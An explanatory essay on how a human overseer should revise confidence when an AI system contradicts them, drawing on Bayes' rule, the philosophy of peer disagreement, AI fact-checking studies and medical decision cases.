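# How a Rational Overseer Should Update When an AI System Contradicts Them

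## What does it mean for an AI system to contradict its overseer?

An overseer of an AI system is a person or group who is responsible for judging the system's outputs and can accept or reject them. Overseers check AI-written text for errors, review suggested diagnoses and treatments, and decide whether AI-generated mathematics is sound. When the overseer knows much more than the system, a contradiction between them usually means that the system is wrong. Once the system is right about as often as the overseer, a contradiction may just as well mean that the overseer is wrong.

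Research in several fields bears on how far the overseer's confidence should then move. Philosophers have long studied the same problem between two people, statisticians have studied rules for combining opinions, and psychologists have studied how people respond when a machine's answer differs from their own. But a tidy answer would require a long record of how often the overseer and the system have each been right on similar questions, which overseers usually lack.

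### Three cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and labelled the same sentences. If a rater marks a sentence as accurate and the fact-checker labels it inaccurate, the fact-checker has contradicted the rater.

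*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with sudden shortness of breath, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and a small clot in a minor lung artery. An AI system called PE-TER, which has been in routine use for over five years and is roughly as good as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines do not favor either option.

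In mathematics, the overseer can be a whole field. Many researchers expected, without proof, that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. This exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the result.

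### Credence, track record and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) allows any difference in confidence to count as disagreement, though it notes that this stretches the word a little. Two people who both accept a claim, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with 0.95, disagree in this sense.

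A track record is the set of past cases in which someone compared a judge's answers with the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to the same homework problem. When they differ, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. Few overseers have such a clear record. The fact-checking study scored answers against labels from high-quality human raters, which are a good but imperfect substitute for the truth. Dr Parker is worse off, because she will never learn how her patient would have done on the other treatment.

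Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the claims that a calibrated judge puts at 80% turn out to be true. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats this as a norm for credences, alongside the norm that they behave as probabilities. Jain and colleagues got a confidence figure for their fact-checker by running it 50 times on a sentence, discarding badly formatted runs, and taking the share of the rest that agreed with the most common label. The figure was fairly well calibrated. But a judge can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, for example by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question in a set where half the answers are yes.

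Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a new piece of evidence calls for. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1, because 0.8 is four times 0.2. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

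To use invented numbers, suppose the rater's credence that the sentence is accurate is 0.8. The fact-checker labels 90% of inaccurate sentences "inaccurate", but also 15% of accurate ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.15/0.90, or 1/6, so her odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:6, which is a credence of 0.4. If the same label came from a poorer fact-checker, one that flags 60% of inaccurate sentences and 30% of accurate ones, the ratio would be 1/2 and her credence should fall only to about 0.67.

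The fact-checker's error rates in the example have to hold for sentences like this one, which the rater has already examined and found convincing. If the fact-checker tends to miss the same errors she misses, its general error rates don't apply here.

### Four sources of contradiction

An overseer has to ask why the two answers differ before applying the formula. Pozzi and colleagues separate disagreements over what the evidence is, over how much weight it deserves, and over values, and they argue that each needs its own response. The fact-checking study suggests another possibility, that the two sides were answering different questions.

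An AI system may contradict its overseer because the two have different information. PE-TER compares the scan and the patient's data with those of similar patients. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. The sensible response is to pool this information before giving any weight to either verdict, and sometimes doing so resolves the contradiction. A rater can open the web pages that the fact-checker found, and Dr Parker can ask whether PE-TER's inputs left out something that matters. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that users should not defer when they have independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not take into account.

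An overseer and an AI system can disagree because they handle the same information differently. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) describes a physician who uses a diagnostic system to help detect breast cancer. With one patient, the physician has copied the treatment history wrongly from the file, and the system's output is correct. With another, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone who feels well. In both cases the remedy is to find the slip and side with whoever did not make it. With a further patient, the physician sees no cancer, the system reports an early stage, and there is no slip to find. Sharing evidence cannot help, since both already have it. Track records matter most here, because the only thing left to compare is how reliably each reads such images. The mathematicians' case is similar, since the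 AI's proof relied on no secret facts about matrices, but they have the unusual option of checking the derivation.

**Different aims or values.** PE-TER's recommendation guards against the clot, and Dr Parker's plan guards against a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both are risk-averse, but about different risks. PE-TER and Dr Parker could assign the same probability to every outcome and still disagree, in which case no record of accuracy would show whose plan is better. Such a disagreement gives Dr Parker a reason to ask which risk the patient would rather run, but no reason to change her credence about the clot.

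An apparent contradiction can come from a misunderstood question. Raters in the fact-checking study could mark a sentence "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed", "Accurate" or "Doesn't require attribution". For the analysis, Jain and colleagues counted every label except "Accurate" as "Inaccurate". That is a reasonable way to get a yes-or-no score, but it can create contradictions where nobody disagrees. A rater who marks a sentence "Doesn't require attribution" may see nothing wrong with it, yet be counted as disagreeing with a fact-checker who labels it "Accurate". The right response is to restate the question and ask again, without revising any credence.

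Real contradictions often mix these sources, and an overseer who sees only a verdict may not know which are involved. The overseer can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the fact-checker was in effect answering some other question, in which case it would output "inaccurate" half the time whether or not the sentence was accurate. The chance of that label is now 0.78 for an inaccurate sentence and 0.255 for an accurate one. The likelihood ratio is about 1/3, so her credence that the sentence is accurate should fall to roughly 0.57 instead of 0.4, and she should still think it more likely accurate than not.

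### Changing a belief and changing an action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor, Laksha, who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. Her colleagues think the two are equally good. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she cannot avoid deciding about treatment, because waiting is a decision not to operate.

A contradiction can rightly change what an overseer does without changing what they believe to be most likely. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a patient whose symptoms fit either a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach complaint. The physician suspects the stomach, but the hospital's AI flags a high probability of a cardiac event. If the physician's credence in heart trouble was 0.05, and such alerts are six times as common in patients who have it as in those who do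 not, the credence should rise to 0.24. The physician should still think the stomach is the more likely cause, but should very probably admit the patient anyway, because sending a heart patient home is so much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. A contradiction can also change a belief without changing what the overseer does. A programmer who learns that the exponent is 9/4 has no code to change, because the result does not affect practical computing.

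An overseer can also do more than say yes or no. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, order another test or refer the patient to a specialist. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, but this power over actions doesn't determine what they should believe.

A rater can also update correctly and still end up with an unreasonable belief. If she carelessly started at 0.99, a contradiction from the better of the two fact-checkers should lower her confidence only to about 0.94. She would still be far too confident, because her starting confidence was too high.

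### Is it disagreement at all?

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can disagree with anyone. As Kempt and colleagues describe the worry, a diagnostic system detects patterns without knowing what they represent, and we do not disagree with a parrot that repeats what it has learned. They also think that talking about "disagreement" does practical harm, because it pushes doctors to justify themselves against something that may lack common sense. Pozzi and colleagues keep the word but say they do not mean to imply that AI systems are full agents.

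The usual reply is that an output can be evidence without any beliefs behind it, as long as it depends on the facts. A canary's collapse in a coal mine is evidence of carbon monoxide even though the canary has no beliefs about the gas. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which is about machines' reports on their own inner states, draws on an older idea from theories of information that a signal carries information about a source only if it depends on that source in some lawful way. In Bayesian terms, a signal with no such dependence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. The parrot's phrase seems to fail as evidence because the parrot would squawk it whatever the truth was, not because the parrot doesn't understand it.

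*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a version of the reply for language models. Their sentences may be only "quasi-assertions", with no intention behind them, but a sentence may still pass on knowledge if a prior state of information reliably causes it. An airport announcement is as useful from a computer as from an employee. Lange also suggests that epistemic authority may rest on reliability rather than on beliefs or an intention to communicate. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who act on AI outputs, and trust them more in some domains than others, already treat those outputs as evidence.

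Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that words like "testimony" and "deference" imply that the source has a mind, and proposes modeling AI systems as human testifiers without claiming that they have mental states. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the categories of scientific instrument and expert need not exclude each other.

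Treating a judgement as a mere instrument reading may be more awkward between people than between an overseer and an AI system. Marušić and White, in *Disagreement and alienation*, argue that partners in a shared inquiry owe each other answers, and that this rules out treating each other's conflicting judgements as evidence in the dispute. Few would say that anyone owes a fact-checker the same. How overseers should treat their own judgement is a harder question. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) asks whether a person should regard their own judgement, too, as an instrument reading. If so, it is hard to see what would justify favouring it without some prior reason to think it more reliable.

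None of this obliges the overseer to give in. Kempt and colleagues conclude that a physician must consider a reasonable output, and should have reasons for rejecting it, without treating the system as an agent.

### Two ways to get the weight wrong

Automation bias, or over-reliance, means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Dismissal means giving it too little weight, and psychologists study one form of this as algorithm aversion. In the example where the rater's credence should fall from 0.8 to 0.4, a rater who drops to 0.05 has over-relied on the output, and one who drops only to 0.75 has dismissed it.

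Making either error is different from being wrong. If the sentence turns out to be accurate, a rater who moved to 0.4 was unlucky rather than biased, while a rater who ignored the label still dismissed good evidence.

A rater can dismiss contradictions while still counting agreement as evidence. With the same fact-checker, the label "accurate" should raise her confidence from 0.8 to about 0.97, and "inaccurate" should lower it to 0.4. Before seeing the label, she should expect "accurate" 70% of the time and "inaccurate" 30% of the time. Weighted by those probabilities, the two results average to her original 0.8. If she raises her confidence after every agreement but ignores every contradiction, it will drift upwards whatever the truth is.

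Harm from dismissal may be harder to notice in medicine because there is less research on it. Pozzi and colleagues found plenty of literature on possible malpractice when AI displaces clinicians, but very little on patients harmed because someone overruled a correct output. Their example of overruling comes from outside medicine. At Alton Towers, a theme park in England, a person overrode a roller coaster's computerised safety system, and the crash seriously injured five people. The injuries alone do not prove dismissal in the strict sense, which would depend on what the operator knew, including how often the system had stopped the ride for no good reason.

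## What do philosophers say about disagreeing with an equal or a better judge?

Philosophers of disagreement usually start with two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. When they disagree about a matter of fact, at least one has probably made a mistake, but neither can tell who. An overseer is in a similar position when she and an AI system disagree about the same scan and neither reading contains an identifiable error. The principles developed for equals also apply to judges who are better or worse than the overseer.

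### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One of them works out the shares in her head and is highly confident that each person owes $43. A friend does the same and is just as confident that it is $45. The two have done this many times before and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

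Suppose someone had asked her before the meal which of them would more likely be wrong if their answers differed. She would have said both were equally likely. She also knew then that, if their answers did differ, her own calculation would seem right to her. Now they differ and her calculation does seem right, but she expected that, so it gives her no reason to change that judgment. Christensen compares the case to two watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. A person wearing the first watch shouldn't trust it more just because it is on their own wrist.

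The same reasoning applies to better judges. Christensen describes a doctor who is 65% confident in diagnosis A and 35% confident in diagnosis B, while her colleague has the figures reversed. She knows from long experience that the colleague is slightly more reliable. Christensen thinks she should treat the patient for B, even though only her own reasoning seems convincing to her, and suggests asking what you would want if you were the patient. If she should move more than halfway towards the view of a slightly better judge, it is hard to see why she should move much less than halfway towards the view of an equal.

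In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen states a principle called Independence. When you assess how much someone else's belief is worth, in order to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own belief. So the diner can't conclude that her friend slipped just because she herself got $43. She can still consider that her friend has had three glasses of wine, or that she checked the sum twice, since those are facts about how they reasoned, not steps in her own reasoning. An overseer can likewise discount an AI system because it often misreads handwriting, but not because it read this note as "15 mg" and she is sure that the note says "1.5 mg".

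### The equal weight view

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns this idea into a general rule, the equal weight view. Once you find that an adviser disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should match the credence you would have had, before either of you tackled the question, that you would be right in a disagreement of this kind:

new P(I am right) = prior P(I am right | we disagree, in circumstances C)

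"Prior" means setting aside both your detailed thinking about the disputed question and what you know of the adviser's thinking about it. It need not refer to an earlier time. An overseer who made up her mind about a question years before the AI system existed can still ask whom she would expect to be right if she left out her own argument.

Elga counts an adviser as your peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. When you do disagree and one of you must be right, your credence in your own answer should be 50%. Your credence may be only 40% if you could both be wrong, as Janice and Danny were in 20% of their homework disagreements.

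The equal weight view does not require an overseer to give every opinion equal weight. Suppose a rater has outside checks on 50 past disagreements with a fact-checker, and the fact-checker was right in 35 of them. She was right in the other 15, so she should be 30% confident in her own answer when a similar disagreement arises. In Elga's terms, the fact-checker is her superior on these questions. If it had been right in only 5 of the 50, it would be her inferior, and she should be 90% confident in her own answer.

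The circumstances of a disagreement can matter more than a judge's overall record. Elga imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you would have been 80% confident beforehand that the friend would be wrong in a hot-weather disagreement, you should be 80% confident when one occurs, however good the friend is on cooler days. A fact-checker might likewise be better than the overseer in general but poor on sentences about last week's news. But the circumstances can't include every step of the overseer's own reasoning. If they did, she would have to think through the disputed question to work out the prior probability, and would again be judging the AI by her own answer.

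Elga gives no substantive advice on how to rate an adviser's competence, which he regards as a huge question with different answers in different fields. The equal weight view is also not a formula for averaging two credences, although statisticians have proposed several such formulas.

### Scoring an AI by your own opinion

Elga's main argument for the equal weight view is that favouring your own judgment would lead to an absurd result. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever finding out who won, and each starts out thinking the other is an equally good judge. If, contrary to the equal weight view, the first friend can reasonably be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she should expect to have been right in about 70. If she treats the races as independent, she should be more than 99.9% confident that she was right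 in most of them. She would then seem to have excellent evidence that she is the better judge, even though she has only compared her opinions with her friend's. Elga concludes that the 70% confidence was never reasonable.

Philosophers call this mistake bootstrapping. It is like testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, concluding that it is red because it looks red, and counting that as a correct answer.

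An overseer can easily treat her own opinion as evidence that an AI system is less reliable than she is, and a spreadsheet will make this look like measurement. Suppose a rater and an AI fact-checker both label 1,000 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, and they differ on 100. If the rater counts every difference as the fact-checker's error, it scores 90% and she scores 100%. She would get the same figures even if the fact-checker had made no mistakes and all 100 errors were hers. A fact-checker that copied all her mistakes would score 100%. If she then cites the 90% as a reason to overrule the fact-checker, she is using her opinion to support itself.

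Bootstrapping can favour the AI too. Elga notes that a similar argument shows it is wrong to give your own judgement less weight than a peer's. An overseer who sides with the AI in every dispute, and logs each one as her own mistake, will conclude that the AI is the better judge without any outside check. Whichever side she favours, she needs an independent way to settle at least a few disputes, such as a later lab result or an expert who has not seen either answer.

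She can still learn something from disagreement alone if there is enough of it. In an example of Christensen's, everyone owns an almanac. Most almanacs (99%) are right 98% of the time, but the other 1%, whose publisher did no research, are right 1% of the time. You are sure yours is one of the good ones because you know its publisher. You look up the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a stranger's almanac gives the opposite answer. Your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the two almanacs also differ on the next 16 yes-or-no questions you look up, your confidence in the first answer should rise to over 99%, because two good almanacs would almost never differ 17 times in a row.

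Your trust in your almanac came from its publisher and not from the disagreements, so you haven't bootstrapped. An overseer whom an AI system contradicts about nearly everything can reason the same way, as long as she has outside grounds for thinking that she isn't the one who has gone badly wrong. If the AI has done well on outside tests and nobody has tested her, the same disagreements should count against her.

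### The case for favouring your own judgement

On the extra weight view, you should give your own assessment more weight than a peer's because it is yours, so you should move towards the peer, but less than halfway. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson attributes a view of this kind to Ralph Wedgwood, who defends a modest bias towards one's own beliefs.

One argument for keeping your own view is that everyone has to trust their own thinking. Christensen discusses Richard Foley's version. Roughly, I have reason to trust other people because I trust my own mind and theirs are similar, but I lose that reason when they contradict me, because from my point of view they have then become unreliable. Christensen agrees that a friend's different answer is evidence that the friend has made a mistake, but adds that it is also evidence that I have made one.

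Another argument for giving your own judgment extra weight is that otherwise you would hardly have opinions of your own. If you have 99 peers on some question, your own careful thinking seems to count for about a hundredth of your conclusion. Elga accepts this. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you all get one answer and you get another, you should be extremely confident in theirs, provided they worked independently. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, points out that when people believe something because their teacher did, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on a sentence, but all the runs came from one system, so a rater should not treat them as 50 peers who outvote her.

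The extra weight view is most attractive when you have been very careful. Suppose the diner does the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it in several ways on a calculator, always getting $43. Her friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Many people feel that she should hardly change her mind. Christensen largely agrees, but his explanation doesn't give her own judgment extra weight. Two people using such reliable methods would almost never get different answers, so something odd has probably happened. Perhaps one of them is joking or only pretended to check. She can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for her friend. In the original example, however, the likely explanation is an ordinary mistake in mental arithmetic, which she can't rule out in her own case.

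An overseer who has checked something thoroughly can therefore stick to her view to some extent. But this only covers failures she would notice in herself. If she has misunderstood a technical term, she will misunderstand it again every time she checks.

### Does it matter who read the evidence correctly?

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that two equally able people are not in the same position if only one of them has weighed the evidence properly. Similarly, one of two equally good chess players can lose a game without being the worse player in general. On this right-reasons view, the person who has judged the evidence correctly can reasonably keep her belief, and the other person should change theirs.

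Kelly supports this by asking why actual disagreement should matter more than possible disagreement. Kelly compares a world where a puzzle divides experts roughly in half with one where the arguments are exactly the same but all the experts happen to prefer the same answer. A student who has studied every argument doesn't seem to have a better reason for confidence in the second world, since she can see that equally clever people might have disagreed. Kelly thinks her confidence should depend on how good the arguments are.

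Christensen replies that we always know we could be mistaken, and an actual disagreement makes it more likely that we are. He imagines an ordinary diner whose answer differs from the one 17 arithmetic whizzes agree on. It would be grossly irrational for the diner to stay just as confident, even if the whizzes are wrong. He also imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she herself had been given a drug that makes 99% of people err at such tasks. She ought to get someone to check the dose, even if she is among the 1% who don't err.

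Kelly later gave up the strict version of the view. In his example, a mathematician working alone proves a conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently and mistakenly declares it unsound. Kelly now thinks she should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she is the one who judged the proof correctly.

But Kelly still thinks the original evidence counts. Suppose it supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person judges it correctly and has a credence of 0.2, while a peer misjudges it and has 0.8. If they both move to 0.5, the result depends only on their starting opinions, not on the evidence. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, and two peers misjudge it and start at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they end up at 0.8, and it would be strange if comparing opinions made that reasonable.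 On Kelly's later view, which he calls the total evidence view, the right credence depends both on the original evidence and on what people have made of it. How much each counts varies from case to case. For example, someone with a genuine proof can mostly keep their confidence when one colleague doubts it, but enough independent peers can outweigh almost any argument.

Christensen agrees that the pair at 0.8 are not being rational. They have responded correctly to each other's opinions, but that shouldn't be expected to make up for misreading the rest of the evidence. He also thinks that the right answer in the 0.2 and 0.8 case is different for an outsider than for the people who disagree. An outsider who sees the evidence and both opinions should end up below 0.5, because the evidence supports 0.2 and the two opinions point in opposite directions. The person who started at 0.2 can't count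 her own opinion as additional support for her reading of the evidence, so the only new evidence she has is that a peer disagrees. If Christensen is right, a manager who reviews a dispute between an overseer and an AI system may reasonably reach a different credence from the overseer's.

Kelly also denies that the bootstrapping argument applies to his view, since he claims you can favour yourself only when you have in fact judged the evidence better, not in every dispute. Elga holds that comparing answers gives you no evidence that you judged better, even when you did. In practice, an overseer will often feel sure that she has read the evidence correctly whether or not she has. Kelly's later view gives her a good reason to go back to the scan or the web pages instead of just counting opinions, but a second look that merely repeats the first shouldn't reassure her much.

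The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, observes that nearly everyone in the debate thinks some disagreements call for a large change of mind and others for almost none. Worsnip proposes that how much you should change your mind depends on how well supported your estimates of reliability are. A rater might estimate that she and a new fact-checker are both right 85% of the time, but base her own figure on hundreds of settled cases and the fact-checker's on little more than a guess. On this account, she can move less towards the fact-checker's view than she would if the fact-checker had an equally long record.

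The equal weight view may also undermine itself. Weatherson points out that able philosophers disagree about it, so by its own standard nobody should be very confident in it. Suppose the equal weight view recommends a credence of 0.5 in some claim and the right-reasons view recommends 0.7. Someone who gives each view a credence of 0.5 might settle on 0.6. But opponents of the equal weight view will dispute that compromise too, and if she keeps splitting the difference with them, her credence in the equal weight view will fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and on towards zero. Weatherson has since become less sure of one principle used to defend this argument. The argument is a problem for anyone who wants a single rule for all disagreements, including disagreements about the rule. It seems less pressing for an overseer who reads X-rays, because she can check independently whether following the rule makes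 her more accurate.

### When the AI's answer looks absurd

The equal weight view allows the diner to favour her own answer when her friend's is absurd. Suppose she gets $28 for her share of a modest dinner, and her friend, who is usually just as reliable, gets $280. Surely she should think her friend is wrong. This seems to conflict with the equal weight view, but Elga answers that the absurdity of the friend's figure is one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before the meal, the diner would have said that if they disagreed and her friend's answer struck her as insane, she was much more likely to be right.

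Christensen has a slightly different explanation for a similar case, in which the friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill. One share can't be more than the total. Checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the diner would have thrown out her own answer if it had failed that check. Her friend probably hasn't made the check. Kelly thinks a simpler explanation is that the evidence against $450 is strong enough to overwhelm a peer's opinion.

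Elga's version gives an overseer a test for an AI system that is normally the better judge. She should ask how often it has been right when its answer struck her as crazy. Suppose it has been right in 70% of all disagreements. If it was right in only 5% of those where its answer seemed absurd, she has good reason to reject the next absurd answer. If it was right in 60% of them, her sense of absurdity is a poor guide, and she should think the AI is probably right this time too. Elga makes a similar point about two friends who often find each other's answers insane, and who have each had to admit they were wrong about half the time.

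Few overseers will have enough of these cases to calculate a percentage, so they also need to consider what the reaction is based on. It deserves most trust when it comes from a simple check that the AI has probably not made. If a system recommends a hundred times the maximum dose on the label, someone has probably confused the units, however good the system usually is. A mere feeling that the answer must be wrong deserves less trust. Christensen imagines two people with equally excellent records who can each just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. If they disagree, each should lose confidence, even though each still finds their own answer obvious.

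Being surprised by a view isn't enough reason to dismiss it either. Nothing mathematicians had proved about matrix multiplication ruled out an exponent of 9/4, so their surprise justified checking the AI's proof but not rejecting it unread. Weatherson notes that if we could disregard everyone whose view we regard as mistaken, the equal weight view would never apply. We can disregard someone only if their view is so outrageous that we wouldn't defer to anyone who held it.

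### Moral and political questions

An overseer can follow the Independence principle only if she has some way to assess the AI apart from the question in dispute. Elga thinks this is rarely possible with deep moral and political disagreements. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Even if Ann sets aside her thinking about abortion, these other disagreements lead her to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She does not count Beth as a peer, so she need not give Beth's view equal weight.

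Elga argues that if Ann set aside the related questions as well, she would lose so much of her moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability. In multiplication, by contrast, Ann can judge Beth's reliability from Beth's training and past results, without taking any view on the problem in front of them.

Christensen isn't sure that Elga is right. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which might give Ann some independent basis for assessing her. He proposes that the pressure to change your mind should depend on how strong your independent reasons are for trusting the other person's judgement. As a disagreement spreads to more questions, those reasons usually weaken, and the pressure gradually drops. This would also explain why you needn't worry much about a stranger in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone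 is deluded. The stranger disputes almost everything you could use to assess him, so you have no strong independent reason to think him reliable.

Elga's position is awkward for AI oversight, because an overseer who reviews an AI system's answers about abortion would count it as a peer mainly if it already shared her outlook. Another overseer with the opposite politics could apply the equal weight view just as correctly and trust a different system. Elga does say that people should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires far more deference than most people show. But a track record would not help the two overseers agree on which system to trust, because they would disagree about which past answers were right. They may have a better chance of agreeing on how to check the factual parts of a political dispute, such as whether a punishment reduced crime.

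### When the overseer knows something the AI doesn't

Elga also has two formulas for complete deference to someone's judgement, and the difference between them matters whenever the two sides have different information. In both, P stands for your own probabilities and P′ for the adviser's. You treat an adviser as an "expert" about a claim H if:

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

Elga's example is a weather forecaster. If her probability of rain is 60%, yours should be 60% too. This makes sense only if she knows everything relevant that you know and you have no doubts about her judgement. Suppose instead that you have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster's probability is 5%, but she doesn't know about the seeding. You should then treat her as a "guru":

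P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is the seeding, which you know about and she doesn't. Your probability should be the one she would have if she learned about it.

Dr Parker is in this position with PE-TER, the system that recommends blood thinners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PE-TER puts the risk of a serious bleed at 4%. The patient has told Dr Parker about taking a painkiller that is not in the file. If she treats PE-TER as an expert, she adopts the 4% and ignores the painkiller. If she treats it as a guru, she adopts the figure it would give with the painkiller included. The easiest way to get that figure is to enter the new fact and run the system again. If PE-TER has no field for it, she has to estimate. Suppose people who go on to bleed are three times as likely to be taking the painkiller as people who don't. The odds of a bleed then rise from 4:96 to 12:96, or about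 11%.

X has to be information, not just a contrary verdict. If Dr Parker simply feels that the risk is higher, she has nothing to enter, and under the guru formula her feeling gets no further weight. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should set their own judgement aside so completely. The information also has to be new to the system. If the painkiller was already in the file, she would be counting it twice.

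Good calibration doesn't justify treating an AI system as an expert. When a well-calibrated fact-checker labels many sentences with 80% confidence, about 80% of the labels are correct, but the rater has no special knowledge of most of those sentences. If one sentence says that her local library is open on Sundays, and she saw last week that it had closed for good, she should not be 80% confident in the label "accurate".

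Elga thinks that it is rarely reasonable to treat anyone as an expert or a guru without limit. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain of your own ability to recognise one. So an overseer with private information usually needs to work out what the AI would conclude if it had that information, and then how far to trust that conclusion. She can judge how far to trust it from past disagreements that remained after the AI had the same information as she did. If she also counts disputes that arose because the AI lacked information, she will underestimate its judgement.

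## How far should one contradiction move the overseer?

An overseer and an AI system sometimes still disagree after sharing all their information. If the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right, and the overseer can estimate the chance that it is the AI from how often each is right on similar questions.

### If their errors are independent

Let a be the probability that the AI is right and h the probability that the overseer is. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the overseer is no more likely to slip on the questions the AI gets wrong than on the others. The AI is then right and the overseer wrong with probability a(1 − h), and the opposite happens with probability h(1 − a). When they disagree, one of these two things has happened, so:

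P(AI right | they disagree) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Jain and colleagues measured both accuracies on 1,918 sentences. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of their human raters was right on 80.6%. With a = 0.877 and h = 0.806, the formula gives the AI about a 0.63 chance of being right when it contradicts the majority. The raters should therefore think the AI is probably right in such cases, though it will be wrong in more than a third of them. An individual rater was right only 75.1% of the time on average, so a rater working alone should put the AI's chance of being right at about 0.70.

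On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was 60.5% accurate and the raters' majority was 71.3% accurate. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.38 that the AI is right when they disagree. On the other 1,638 sentences, the totals imply accuracies of roughly 92% for the AI and 82% for the majority, which raise the probability to about 0.72. The raters should therefore generally favour the AI, but trust their own majority on the low-confidence sentences. An overseer who can see the AI's confidence should use whichever of these two figures applies instead of the overall 0.63.

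Sorting cases in this way helps only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would not have helped an overseer decide which answers to trust.

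Small differences in accuracy matter more when both judges are very good. If a judge who is right 99% of the time contradicts one who is right 98% of the time, the better judge is about twice as likely to be right as the other, because they make half as many errors. With the same one-point gap between 60% and 59%, the better judge has only a 51% chance of being right.

### If they make the same mistakes

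People's errors and AI systems' errors are rarely independent, because some questions are hard for everyone and a misleading web page can fool both. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared committees of three people with AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual AI models on 999 images in a test of spotting synthetic legal evidence. The overlap may also be hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that attempts to make language models err differently from people, for example by prompting them to reason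 against the human view, did not work reliably.

The overseer can drop the independence assumption if she knows one more number, the share of questions on which she and the AI disagree. Take 2,000 sentences like those in the fact-checking study. The fact-checker is right on 1,754 and the raters on 1,612, so it leads by 142. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and neither gains on the other. The whole lead must come from the sentences on which they disagree. If there are 200 of those, the fact-checker must be right on 171 and the raters on 29, since no other pair of numbers adds up to 200 and differs by 142. The AI is therefore right in about 86% of the disagreements. Writing d for the share of questions on which they disagree:

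P(AI right | they disagree) = 1/2 + (a − h) / (2d)

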